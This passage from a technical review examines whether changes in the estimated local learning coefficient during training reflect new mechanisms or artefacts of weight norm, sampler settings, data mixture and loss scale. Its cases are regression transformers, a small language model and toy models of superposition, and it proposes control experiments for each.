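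The collapse could therefore produce an estimation artefact in the final layer and a real change in degeneracy in earlier ones. A researcher could separate the two by rescaling the checkpoint from step 320,000. Multiplying each small layer-normalization weight and its shift by some factor, and dividing the column that multiplies their output by the same factor, leaves the network's output and the exact LLC unchanged. This can restore the weights to their earlier size as long as they are not exactly zero. If the estimate then rose most of the way back to its peak, the fall would be mainly an artefact.

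### What the Hessian comparison rules out

Hoogland and colleagues compared the estimate with the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. These curvature measures fell along with the estimate in the first part of stage 3. They rose again from about step 120,000, just before the estimate began its larger fall. The curvature measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries.

This rules out a drop in the largest curvatures as the cause of the fall in stage 4, but a drop in curvatures near the sampler's threshold of 0.2 could still have caused it. Suppose ten directions steepen from a curvature of 5 to 10 while a hundred others flatten from 0.2 to 0.02. The trace rises by 32, but the estimate falls by about 20. The exact LLC stays the same because every direction is still quadratic.

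Hoogland and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that the LLC detects finer degeneracy that the Hessian statistics miss, but quadratic directions alone can produce such a mismatch. The full distribution of eigenvalues would be more informative than the trace, and measuring it should be feasible for a network this small. If the number of curvatures above 0.2 fell by about as much as the drop in the LLC estimate implies, changes in curvature would be enough to explain that drop. Researchers would still need to find out whether those directions had only become flatter or had stopped affecting the loss altogether.

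### The learning-rate schedule

The learning rate rose linearly for the first 250,000 steps, peaked at 0.003, and then fell linearly toward zero. It roughly tripled during stage 3, from about 0.0005 to 0.0015. In stage 4 it doubled to its peak and then dropped to about 0.0022. All five seeds used the same schedule, so their agreement doesn't show whether the stages depend on the schedule.

A higher learning rate can lower the estimate by keeping the loss further above its minimum, as in the ResNet-18 experiments. Stage 5 gives a rough limit on this effect. As the learning rate fell toward zero, the weights should have settled and removed most of the excess loss, yet the loss fell by only 0.029. The excess at the start of the stage was therefore at most about 0.029, unless the minimum itself rose or some directions were too flat for the weights to settle in time. Multiplying by nβ gives a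 possible reduction in the estimate of 1.9, which is far smaller than 56.4.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the estimate simply followed the current learning rate. If it had, it should have turned upward when the learning rate peaked, around step 250,000, but it kept falling until step 320,000.

The schedule could still have caused the collapse itself. Suppose the prediction depends on the product of two weights, s and u, and the average gradient with respect to that product is zero. If the gradient on one batch is g, a step of plain SGD with learning rate η changes s to s − ηgu and u to u − ηgs. This multiplies their sum by 1 − ηg and their difference by 1 + ηg. When g varies randomly around zero with variance σ², the typical sizes of the sum and difference both shrink at a rate of about ½η²σ² per step. Noise alone can therefore push an unused pair of weights toward zero,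 and doubling the learning rate quadruples the rate at which they shrink.

This calculation may not carry over to the regression model, which was trained with Adam, because Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient. The run also had no weight decay, so no explicit penalty was shrinking the weights. Hoogland and colleagues call the collapse a clear example of implicit regularization, a tendency of the optimizer or the architecture to favour simpler solutions, but that term doesn't explain why the collapse happened.

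To test whether the rising learning rate was necessary for the weights to collapse and the estimate to fall, a researcher could copy the checkpoint at step 40,000 and continue training at the rate it had then. If both changes still occurred, neither would depend on a rising rate. If the weights kept their size and the estimate stayed level, the schedule would be the likely cause of both changes in the original run. If the estimate fell without a collapse in the weights, that would count against the layer-normalization conjecture. A lower rate might only delay the changes, so the run would have to be long, and repeating it at several constant rates would also help. But no constant-rate run could separate an estimation artefact from a real change in degeneracy, because the shrinking weights could cause either.

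Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, ran a similar experiment to study a different question. They trained larger networks, with up to 2.65 million parameters, on a similar task without weight decay. The learning rate rose to 0.003 over the first 50,000 steps and stayed there for the remaining 100,000. The estimated LLC still fell late in training in all their models, so the pattern can occur without a falling learning rate.

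The evidence is less clear for a rising learning rate. Carroll and colleagues varied the number of different vectors t in the training data. In some models, the error on new vectors was lowest close to or during the general fall in the estimate. For models trained on 128 to 256 vectors, that minimum came between steps 14,700 and 29,700, when the learning rate was still warming up, so the fall may have started during warmup too. Carroll and colleagues suspect that layer-normalization weights also collapsed in these models, but they inferred this from the similarity of the LLC curves.

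Their sampler used a much weaker penalty, with γ = 0.01 and nβ = 30. In principle this lowers the threshold γ/nβ from 0.2 to about 0.0003 and would make the estimate far less sensitive to the size of the weights. But their small step size removes most of this benefit. With samples from steps 2,500 to 4,000 of each chain, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.14 to reach half its maximum contribution. The two studies therefore had similar resolution, and an artefact from weakening curvature could appear in both.

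The same experiments show how a general decline can hide a change of mechanism. With an intermediate number of training vectors, a network first learns a general method, close to ridge regression, that works for any t, and later switches to predictions specialized to its training vectors. Carroll and colleagues expected the estimate to rise during the switch. In some models it jumped at about the right time, but in others, where the switch came close to the general decline, the jump was weak or absent. They suggest finding a way to prevent the collapse so that the competition between the two methods is easier to see.

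### Whether the collapse counts as a new mechanism

The post *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, which accompanied the original paper, describes falls in the LLC as a form of compression, in which the model discards information as it moves to simpler algorithms with the same performance. A simpler algorithm would be a new mechanism. The layer-normalization conjecture doesn't require one, because some parameters can stop mattering while the rest of the network works as before.

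The main mechanism was probably already in place by the end of stage 2. The network could learn from its examples by then, and its ability to refine its predictions with later examples had levelled off by about step 23,000. The loss fell by only 0.12 over stages 3 and 4 together, compared with 2.21 in stage 2. The network kept improving on the first few examples, but it did so throughout training, including when the estimate was rising.

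However, its behaviour on unusual inputs did change. Hoogland and colleagues tested it on x values drawn with a larger variance than in training. Between steps 75,000 and 130,000, its errors grew when the variance was more than about three times the training value. Its predictions for much larger inputs, which had been close to zero, moved away from zero. But it kept improving on sequences with unusually large t. The function it computed therefore changed during this period, even though its performance on typical data stayed almost the same.

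This loss of robustness is unlikely to have lowered the estimate directly, because very large inputs are so rare in the training distribution that they have little effect on the sampled loss. Most of the deterioration also came in stage 3, before the larger fall in the estimate. The loss of robustness could be a side effect of the collapse, if the entries that vanished had helped keep predictions small on large inputs. In that case the network lost part of an existing mechanism rather than gaining a new one.

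The attention heads are a better candidate for a new mechanism. Some came to attend consistently to the previous token, others to previous x or y values. But their patterns had started to form in stage 2, and an attention pattern alone doesn't show what a head contributes to the prediction. Ablating the same heads at steps 40,000 and 320,000 would show whether they took on a new role in between. If ablating each head raised the loss by similar amounts at the same sequence positions at both checkpoints, a degeneracy change or an artefact would more likely explain the fall.

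### Sorting without layer normalization or weight decay

In experiments posted online, two researchers removed layer normalization and weight decay from a small transformer that sorts lists of numbers. The standard model had one layer with two attention heads. Its estimated LLC peaked at around step 1,000, then fell as the heads divided the range of numbers between them.

The estimate also fell in each modified version. Without weight decay, it fell as the heads began to specialize, although they overlapped more than in the standard model. Without layer normalization, the model learned much more slowly. The estimate peaked at step 27,000 and fell until step 60,000, but the model reached only about 90% accuracy. With neither, the model sorted perfectly. Its estimate peaked shortly before step 400, fell slowly until step 10,000, and then rose slightly.

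A late fall in the estimate therefore doesn't require layer normalization or weight decay. This weakens the general claim that shrinking layer-normalization weights cause such falls, but the fall in the regression model could still have a different cause from the one in the sorting models. In the sorting models, the heads visibly reorganised during the fall, which may count as a new mechanism. Head specialization can't be the whole explanation, because the estimate also fell in a model with only one head, as its weights became more regular and its accuracy stayed constant.

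The sorting models were also trained on cross-entropy, so growing confidence could have flattened the loss after they had learned to sort. This fits one experiment, in which the estimate did not fall when the researchers added noise to the training data. Noise would keep a model from becoming very confident, but the heads also failed to divide the numbers between them, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two explains the result. The regression model was trained on squared error, which has no such confidence effect, so the fall in its estimate needs another explanation.

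## Small language models: which data the estimate depends on

The regression model trained on only one kind of problem, whereas text mixes several kinds of prediction. Some words follow almost automatically from the one before, others depend on a bracket opened many words earlier, and many are impossible to predict. A language model learns these patterns at different times. The tokens that shape its loss landscape therefore change during training, even if the text always comes from the same source, and the estimated LLC can change with them.

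### Five stages in a two-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model on the Pile, a large public collection of varied documents. The model has two layers of eight attention heads each and no feed-forward layers. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens and divided the training run into five stages.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Main development |
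|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | predicts from the previous token alone |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | uses token positions; learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads form |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads form |
| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | no significant change found |

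The evidence for new mechanisms is stronger in some stages than in others. The evidence for the use of positions includes an ablation, in which setting the positional embedding to zero made almost no difference before step 900 but raised the loss afterwards. The evidence for the previous-token and induction heads is mainly attention patterns, not ablations. The heads that later formed the induction circuit had begun to read one another's output in stage 2, so the stages do not separate the mechanisms cleanly.

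The learning rate stayed at 0.001 throughout, so neither warmup nor decay can explain the curve, including the rise in stage 5. The sampler also used the same batches of text and the same random noise at every checkpoint, which removes random differences between checkpoints. In the regression model, fresh batches and noise gave a rougher curve with the same overall shape. Reusing batches and noise doesn't remove errors that all the checkpoints share. If the batches happened to contain too much code, for example, every estimate would depend too much on code, and the curve would still look smooth.

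Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds and found stages 1 to 4 each time. They also saw stage 5 split further in three of the runs, but drew no conclusions from this because the late estimates were noisy. Stages 1 to 4 are therefore reproducible, but any drift caused by the optimizer or the data would also appear in all five runs.

They plotted the weight norm beside the LLC but did not control for it. Weight decay removed 0.005% of each weight per step, which by itself would shrink the weights by about 63% over 20,000 steps. The norm could therefore still have been adjusting during stage 5, which lasted 33,000 steps.

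### How the boundaries depend on the method

Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries by smoothing the LLC curve with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical fit, and computing its slope against the logarithm of training time. They placed a boundary wherever the size of the slope reached a local minimum below a chosen tolerance. They note that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and the use of log time.

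The slope against log time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number t. Both are zero at a peak or trough, so the boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 would be the same in ordinary time. At steps 900 and 17,000, the curve only slows down between two rises, so those boundaries depend on which time scale is used. Per step, the estimate rose about four times as fast in stage 2 as in stage 4, but per unit of log time it rose slightly more slowly in stage 2, by 11.4 compared with 12.4. A curve that rose in proportion to log t would have no plateau in log time but would keep flattening in ordinary time.

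Drift from another cause can also remove a boundary between stages. The estimate falls by about 5.9 per unit of log time in stage 3, so an upward drift at that rate, about half the average rate in stage 2, would cancel the fall. Something similar may happen in practice. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* reports three more networks trained in the same way. In some runs the whole-model estimate did not fall in stage 3, but in every run the estimates for a large group of individual heads began to fall after stage 2.

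How the text is split into tokens may also affect the stage boundaries. The model used a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this made the plateau at the end of stage 1 more prominent, because each pair of tokens would be much rarer with a larger vocabulary.

They also trained a one-layer model, in which the estimate dropped between steps 400 and 900. They did not investigate the cause closely. By step 900 this model had learned to predict from the previous token and was starting to use positions. The two-layer model's behaviour had changed in the same way, but its estimate had been rising.

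The sampler is one possible reason for the drop. The step size was 0.003 and γ was 300 for the one-layer model, compared with 0.001 and 100 for the two-layer model. On a quadratic loss, the one-layer settings are stable only up to a curvature of about 48, compared with 180 for the two-layer settings, and directions with curvature just below the limit badly inflate the estimate. With the one-layer settings, a direction with curvature 40 would contribute about 3.0 instead of the ideal 0.37. If its curvature fell to 20, its contribution would fall to 0.66. The drop could therefore have occurred because a few steep directions became modestly flatter. Repeating the estimates at the same checkpoints with a smaller step size would test this.

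### Common and rare tokens

The estimate depends on the data. For example, suppose common tokens make up 90% of the text and rare tokens 10%. Each group constrains a different direction in parameter space, and the loss on that group alone has a curvature of 50 in that direction. In the average loss, the curvatures are 45 and 5. With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, the two directions contribute 0.45 and 0.25 to the estimate, for a total of 0.70.

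If the network then becomes more confident about the common tokens, the cross-entropy loss flattens and the curvature for those tokens falls from 50 to 5. The total drops to 0.49, although the network still makes its predictions in the same way.

| Text used for the estimate | Before | After | Exact LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% common, 10% rare | 0.70 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 50% common, 50% rare | 0.83 | 0.58 | 1 |
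| Common tokens only | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Rare tokens only | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

(All estimates use the quadratic formula with an ideal sampler.)

The exact LLC is 1 for any mixture that contains both groups, because the proportions change only how steep the loss is. But the estimate depends on the proportions even when the network stays the same. Measuring each group separately shows where the drop came from, since the estimate for rare tokens does not change.

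In real text, this effect should be strongest for tokens that the network can learn to predict almost with certainty. Where several continuations remain likely, the loss keeps some curvature however well the network learns. As training goes on, the estimate may therefore depend less on the predictable tokens and more on the uncertain ones.

### Weak patterns and the inverse temperature

A pattern's curvature in the average loss is its own curvature multiplied by its frequency. With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, a pattern with curvature 50 reaches half its maximum contribution at a frequency of 10%. If the same pattern made up 1% of the text, nβ would have to be 200 to give the same contribution at the same γ. The inverse temperature therefore controls which patterns in the data count towards the estimate.

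The same idea lies behind Chen and Murfet's theorem that the estimate barely responds to weak patterns. They treat the data as a table of probabilities for each continuation after each context, and use singular value decomposition to split the table into patterns called modes. Each mode pairs a group of contexts with the tokens that tend to follow them. In one mode they found in the Pile, contexts such as "in order" and "in response" go with the token "to". If one token always follows another and never appears elsewhere, the two form a mode whose strength is the square root of the pair's frequency, so a pair with a frequency of one in 10,000 has a strength of 0.01.

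Their proof compares two samplers that start at the same checkpoint and receive the same noise. One uses all the data, and the other uses data without the weak modes. Suppose the gradients of the two losses differ by at most A, and the losses themselves by at most B. Each step can then push the chains apart by at most ½ε·nβ·A, while the localization penalty pulls both back towards the checkpoint. If no curvature exceeds M, and nβM is less than γ, the penalty keeps the chains within a distance of A/(γ/nβ − M). If the gradient is never larger than Q, then for a constant step size and large samples the two estimates differ by at most about

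nβQA / (γ/nβ − M) + 2nβB.

For a Pythia language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Chen and Murfet give the settings nβ = 10 and γ = 300, and they consider Q = 10 reasonable. The curvature bound M must then be below 30. With M = 20, the limit on the difference between the estimates is 10A + 20B, so A = 0.05 and B = 0.025 would guarantee a difference of no more than about 1. Raising nβ tightens the conditions on A and B, so fewer modes are weak enough to ignore.

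Real language models probably don't meet the curvature condition. Chen and Murfet could not find measurements for large transformers and cite a largest curvature of 150 in a small image classifier. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* gives a largest curvature of about 5,000 for the two-layer language model during training, though apparently from only a few text samples. The theorem requires a largest curvature below 4.6 at Hoogland and colleagues' settings. A curvature of 5,000 would also be far above the stability limit of plain SGLD on a quadratic loss. The chains may have stayed bounded because cross-entropy rises more slowly than a parabola far from the minimum, but the quadratic formula would not describe the samples in the high-curvature directions.

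The theorem therefore explains how an estimate could ignore weak patterns, but does not guarantee that it does so in these networks. It also assumes that the weak modes produce little gradient. Chen and Murfet justify this assumption partly by arguing that a network has trouble learning fine distinctions before it has learned coarse ones. If they are right, fewer patterns can be ignored as training proceeds, and the estimate may come to depend on new parts of the data even at a fixed nβ.

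### Estimates for single heads and kinds of text

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* introduces two ways to narrow down the source of a change. A weight-refined LLC lets the sampler change only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. A data-refined LLC lets the sampler change all the weights but measures the loss on a chosen kind of text. Researchers can also combine the two.

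The paper applies both methods to Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model. The weight-refined curves for the model's attention heads were similar early in training and then diverged. Automatic clustering of the curves matched the heads' functions: attending to the previous token, attending to the current token, continuing repeated sequences, or memorizing multigrams (common groups of tokens, not always adjacent). In the second layer, heads that memorized more multigrams tended to end with higher estimates. Clusters fitted to one training run largely transferred to three others.

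The two induction heads ended with nearly identical estimates on the Pile, but on code from GitHub one had a much higher estimate than the other. Ablation supported this difference, since removing the head with the higher code estimate did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters. The code estimates also suggested that this head had formed several thousand steps after the other, and ablating each head in turn confirmed the delay.

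The paper compares estimates for the whole network on the Pile, children's stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts, several human languages and code. The curves were close to vertically shifted copies of the original, except on code. Their shared shape could come from a mechanism that every kind of text uses or from a change in weight norm. Code is more informative because the formation of the induction heads stood out more in its curve, as one would expect of such repetitive text.

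The fall in stage 3 was less consistent. It flattened out for the children's stories, the human languages and code, and came slightly earlier for the other datasets, between about steps 5,500 and 8,000. The paper attributes these changes mainly to an increase in nβ, from about 22 in the original estimates to 30. In the published settings, γ also doubled, from 100 to 200, so the threshold γ/nβ rose from 4.6 to 6.7. Whichever setting was responsible, the stage boundary depends on the sampler's settings as well as the network.

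Using the same evaluation text at every checkpoint ensures that changes in the estimate don't come from changes in the sample. The estimate can still change because the network grows more confident about that text or because its weights change size. The most useful comparison is between datasets. If a circuit for repeated code forms, the estimate on code should respond more than the estimate on stories, whereas a change in overall weight size should affect both.

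Data-refined estimates can be distorted because a minimum for the full training data is usually not a minimum for part of it. In the two-group example, suppose both groups also depend on a shared direction. If the common tokens have a slope of 0.05 along it, the rare tokens must have a slope of −0.45 for the average to be zero. With curvature 5, that slope would lower the direction's contribution to an estimate on the rare tokens alone from 0.25 to −0.05. An estimate for a narrow dataset can therefore fall simply because the model was trained mostly on other data.

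This problem affects one of the paper's experiments, in which the loss used to estimate each head's LLC measured how far the two-layer model's predictions departed from those of a trained one-layer model. The estimates showed how much each head still contributed to simple multigrams. From around stage 3, they fell relative to the ordinary estimates for every head. Part of this fall could be a slope effect, because the two-layer model was learning predictions that the one-layer model could not make, which moved it away from the minimum of this loss.

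The difference between heads is stronger evidence. The fall was especially large for the multigram heads in the first layer, even though ablation showed that they still helped predict multigrams. The researchers suspected that these heads had begun passing information to the second layer. At step 8,500, one of them mainly helped complete words such as "transformation". By the end of training, ablating it mostly affected closing brackets, which a second-layer head specialised in. Removing only the first-layer heads' contribution to that second-layer head worsened predictions of nested brackets, starting at about the expected time.

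Here a falling estimate did point to a new mechanism, but the researchers needed ablation to establish it. The two sets of heads grew more closely connected during stage 4, so the rise of 8.62 in that stage can't be attributed to the induction heads alone. The original study missed this circuit, so the lack of a known mechanism in stage 5 is weaker evidence that none formed then.

The paper compares its estimates with Hessian measures and ablation scores, but not with each head's weight norm, which would be an easy comparison to add. The clusters would partly reflect weight size if they disappeared after rescaling each head's query and key matrices, and its value and output matrices, to a common balance.

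### Predictable text makes the weights grow more

The data can also change the estimate indirectly, through the size of the weights. Ding (2026) studied this in *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* by continuing to train Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. Ding shuffled a varying share of the tokens to make the text less predictable.

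The measure of predictability is D, the average uncertainty about the next token, in bits, when only the previous token is known. For thoroughly shuffled text, the measured value levels off at about H = 8. If s is the typical size of the weights in the attention output and feed-forward matrices, and s₀ is its starting value, then

s² − s₀² = C₀ + C₁ · (H − D)^0.59.

C₀ is the growth that occurs even without predictable pairs of tokens, and C₁ is the extra growth from predictability. Both increase with the learning rate. The squared weight size for text with D = 6 would be about 1.6 times that for thoroughly shuffled text at a learning rate of 0.001, but only about 1.15 times at 0.0003.

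If these weights were scale-invariant, a ratio of 1.6 would reduce a curvature of 5 to 3.1. With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, the contribution to the estimate would fall from 0.25 to 0.19. Ding did not estimate the LLC, so this is only a rough guide to the possible effect.

The formula fits moderately well, explaining about 82% of the variation at a given learning rate and predicting weight growth at unseen levels of shuffling with an error of 5.7%. It worked poorly at the end of warmup, when the changing learning rate mattered more than the data. It also predicted too much growth for code, which is predictable largely because it is repetitive. Most of the data's effect was in the feed-forward layers, which Hoogland and colleagues' language model lacks.

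Because that model trained on the same source of text throughout, Ding's result doesn't explain its stage boundaries. The result matters most when researchers compare networks trained on different data, or when the data mixture changes during training. Different data may produce both a different mechanism and a different weight norm. Estimating both networks' LLCs on the same text would remove only the direct effect of the data, so researchers would also need to compare the norms.

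### Reweighting the training data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the data to control which mechanisms form. They trained networks with the same two-layer architecture but weighted the loss on tokens that continue a repeated sequence by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four networks for each weight. They identified these tokens by how their losses covaried with the overall loss when the sampler perturbed individual attention heads.

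When the weight was 0, induction heads hardly formed. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made them form sooner and show stronger induction patterns. Networks with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

These networks could also help explain the original LLC curve. A researcher could estimate the LLC of all 16 throughout training using the same unmodified text. If the fall in stage 3 and the rise in stage 4 also appeared in the networks without induction heads, the induction circuit could not be the main cause. If neither change appeared in those networks, the circuit would be a more likely cause, but the researcher would still have to check whether the reweighting had changed the weight norm.

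In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet estimated the LLC of transformers that decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out sequences that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are wrongly nested, so a network could classify every training example correctly by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. Tests on the missing sequences showed which method it had learned.

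Researchers estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) of 15 trained networks on the original data and on two modified datasets. One dataset included extra sequences that would be correctly nested except for two closing brackets at the end. On this dataset, the estimates rose substantially for networks that checked the nesting but hardly changed for those that counted. The networks were the same each time, so the changes in each network's estimate came entirely from the data.

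The other dataset included extra sequences in which the two counts were almost equal. With this dataset, the estimates fell for all the networks, most of all for those that checked the nesting, although Wang and Murfet had expected them to rise for the counting networks. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for their method, which assumes small changes.

The exact LLC may not have changed in either case. As in the two-group example, it could change for a perfect solution only if the new sequences constrained directions that the old ones had left free. These classifiers were probably trained with cross-entropy, so they may not have had an exact minimum.

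Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new networks on each dataset. On the original data, most networks counted and some checked the nesting, and their average accuracy on the missing sequences was 31%. With the extra almost-nested sequences, all 100 learned to count, and the average fell to 0.4%. With the extra almost-equal sequences, more networks learned to check the nesting, and the average rose to 50%.

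The results fit the theory that, between solutions with equal loss, training favours the one with the lower LLC. But the new sequences also changed the gradients from the first step, which could have made one method easier to learn regardless of its LLC. Estimating the LLC of networks from both training sets on both kinds of data would help separate the direct effect of the evaluation data from a change in the solution. A difference between the networks that appeared on both kinds of data could not come from the choice of evaluation data, though it could still reflect the size of the weights.

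## A toy model of superposition: drift without a transition

Hoogland and colleagues found no new mechanism in the last stage of their language model's training, but they could have overlooked one. In a small enough network, researchers can inspect the whole solution and be more confident that no new mechanism has formed. If the estimated LLC still changes, something else must be causing the change.

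Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, designed a network simple enough for this. Its input is a list of n numbers called features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list x to two numbers using a matrix W with two rows and n columns, then tries to reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

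Here b is a list of n biases, and the loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. Each column of W represents one feature as an arrow in a plane. If the features are rarely zero, the network represents the two most important ones with arrows at right angles and ignores the rest. If they are usually zero, it can represent more than two, which is called superposition. This works because the features seldom interfere with one another and the ReLU removes some of the interference. With five equally important, very sparse features, the arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The forum post *alternative models of superposition* notes that this five-feature model has only 15 parameters.

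### Polygons with known coefficients

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied six features with exactly one active at a time. They showed that various polygons are critical points, where the loss has no slope, and calculated the exact LLC for some of them. They started training near a square, which made transitions between critical points easier to observe. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated LLC rose with each drop.

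| Solution | Features represented | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, sixth output always 0 | 5 | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon, sixth output always 1/12 | 5 | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

The two pentagons differ only in what the network outputs for the feature it doesn't represent. In the first, that feature's arrow and bias (three parameters) can vary within limits without changing the loss. In the second, the network always outputs the feature's average value, 1/12, which fixes all three parameters and raises the exact LLC by 3/2. The hexagon represents the feature, which fixes the same number of parameters, so it has the same LLC as the second pentagon. We therefore can't tell even from the exact LLC whether a network has learned a constant or learned to represent a feature. Some training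 runs moved from the first pentagon to the second, but Chen and colleagues never saw one move from a pentagon to the hexagon.

With the same sampler settings everywhere, the chains escaped from some high-loss critical points and gave negative estimates. For the estimates in the table, Chen and colleagues therefore chose a step size for each group of critical points with similar losses, and these step sizes differed by a factor of up to 100. They could not do this during training because they did not know in advance which critical point a run would visit. With fixed settings, the estimate can start too low, making the later rise look larger than it is.

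These experiments show that the estimate changes when a known transition occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that most evidence for the LLC likewise comes from looking back after training and matching changes in the estimate to known events, and that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition. To find out whether the estimate stays level when there is no transition, researchers need a negative control, which is a run that lacks the supposed cause but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the estimate changes just as much in the control, the supposed cause can't be necessary for the change.

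### Twenty seeds and four sparsities

In 2026, a researcher posted an experiment of this kind on a forum. The researcher was interested in a jump in the effective rank of W, a measure of how evenly the matrix uses its two dimensions. In a clean run, the effective rank stayed near 1.81 for a while and then jumped to 2.00, the maximum.

Only about 25% of the 20 seeds at sparsity 0.7 showed this plateau and jump. In those runs, the estimated LLC was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run. It did not respond in the same way when the features first emerged, around step 700, well before the jump.

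The researcher also trained networks at sparsities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3 the network represents exactly two features, so superposition never develops. Yet the LLC estimate drifted about three times as much as at 0.7. The researcher concluded that the drift comes mainly from general changes during training and so is not a reliable sign that a circuit is forming. They recommended using the LLC only alongside other measures, such as effective rank.

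The post doesn't define drift, which could mean the difference between the first and last estimates, or the total movement up and down, which would also include the sampler's random error. The post also doesn't give the sampler's settings or say whether they were the same at every sparsity. It mentions code and a manuscript, but its reference list has neither, so other researchers can't easily check what the threefold difference measures.

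### Two features still have to form

At sparsity 0.3, the network learns without going into superposition. It starts with random weights and ends with two features represented at right angles. By this report's definition, that is a simple new mechanism, and the estimate could reasonably change as it forms. Sparsity 0.3 is therefore a negative control for superposition and the jump in rank, but not for the formation of mechanisms in general.

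Knowing when the drift happened would help test the researcher's conclusion. If most of it came before the two features had settled, we could learn little from the result about drift without a new mechanism. The conclusion would be much stronger if the estimate kept drifting after the arrows had stopped moving relative to one another and the biases were constant.

### How much the loss scale could explain

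Changing the sparsity also changes the loss. If sparsity is the probability that a feature is zero, as Elhage and colleagues define it, each feature is active 70% of the time at sparsity 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7. The forum result fits this definition, since the network kept only two features at sparsity 0.3. A network that always outputs zero has an average squared error per feature of 0.233 at sparsity 0.3 and 0.1 at 0.7, so the loss is about 2.3 times larger at 0.3 even when both networks give the same output.

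For the sampler, this is the same as multiplying nβ by 2.3. The effect depends on the strength of the localization penalty and differs between the curvature and slope terms of the estimate.

| Part of the estimate | Multiplied by, with a strong penalty | Multiplied by, with a weak penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature term | 2.3 | 1 |
| Slope term | 5.4 | 2.3 |

(These are limiting values from the quadratic formula, with the whole loss multiplied by 2.3.)

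With a strong penalty, the fading slope would contribute 5.4 times more to the estimate's rise at sparsity 0.3. If drift means the net rise, the slope would need to account for only about a fifth of it at sparsity 0.7 for the loss scale to produce the whole threefold difference. With a weak penalty, the loss scale alone could not explain a threefold difference, which is why the missing sampler settings matter so much.

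The slope can dominate in practice. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* tracks five networks learning to recognise handwritten digits. The ordinary estimate averaged about −3,160 after one pass through the data, 253 after 40 passes and 373 after 100. Allowing the samples to spread eight times as far from the checkpoint increased the later rise from about 48 to 417 in the same networks. Sampler settings alone can therefore produce much more than a threefold difference in drift.

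The same paper uses a second estimate, the variance of the loss across the samples multiplied by (nβ)², that could help identify a slope effect. On a pure slope, where the loss has no curvature, this estimate is positive and the ordinary one is negative by the same amount, so as the slope fades, the variance-based estimate falls and the ordinary one rises. In the digit networks, the variance-based estimate fell from 1,385 to 180 between passes 1 and 40 while the ordinary estimate rose. The two estimates should also move in opposite directions in the toy model if its drift came from the slope, but both should rise if steeper curvature at a minimum caused it.

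### Matching the loss scale

The easiest test of the loss scale is to divide the loss at sparsity 0.3 by 2.3 during sampling, or to lower nβ by the same factor, with the penalty and step size unchanged. For example, a run with nβ = 30 at sparsity 0.7 would be compared with one at nβ ≈ 13 at sparsity 0.3. If the difference in drift disappeared, the loss scale would be enough to explain it, but if the drift were still three times as large, the overall loss scale could not be the main cause.

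This correction is only approximate because sparsity does not affect all parts of the loss equally. Terms that depend on two features being active together are 5.4 times larger at 0.3. The curvature for a bias whose output is always positive does not change. The error on a feature the network ignores is only about 1.4 times larger once the network has learned to output that feature's average. Repeating both sets of estimates over a range of nβ would show whether the result depends on the chosen factor.

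The toy model allows a more exact test because it has so few parameters. A researcher can calculate the gradient and the full Hessian at each checkpoint and use the formula for a quadratic loss to predict the estimate. If the predicted curve had the same drift as the measured one, ordinary changes in slope and curvature would explain the drift. Any remaining difference would have to come from the sampler or from features of the loss that the quadratic approximation misses, including the degeneracy that the exact LLC measures.

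If the loss scale explains the result, the researcher's practical warning would still hold, because raw drift would be misleading when networks train on different data. But the explanation would be that the estimator's resolution differs between the two sparsities, and the experiment would not show that the exact LLC drifts independently of mechanisms.

### Training speed

Sparser features also take longer to learn because each one appears in fewer examples. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives an extreme case in networks with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. At sparsity 0.99, about 82% of the features seemed to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, but none were after 8,000.

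The difference between sparsities of 0.3 and 0.7 is much smaller, but the network at 0.3 may still get further in the same number of steps. Drift measured over a fixed number of steps could then cover more of the learning at 0.3 than at 0.7. Measuring drift between matching stages in both networks, such as from the emergence of the first two features to the end of training, would reduce this problem.

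### Runs without a jump as controls

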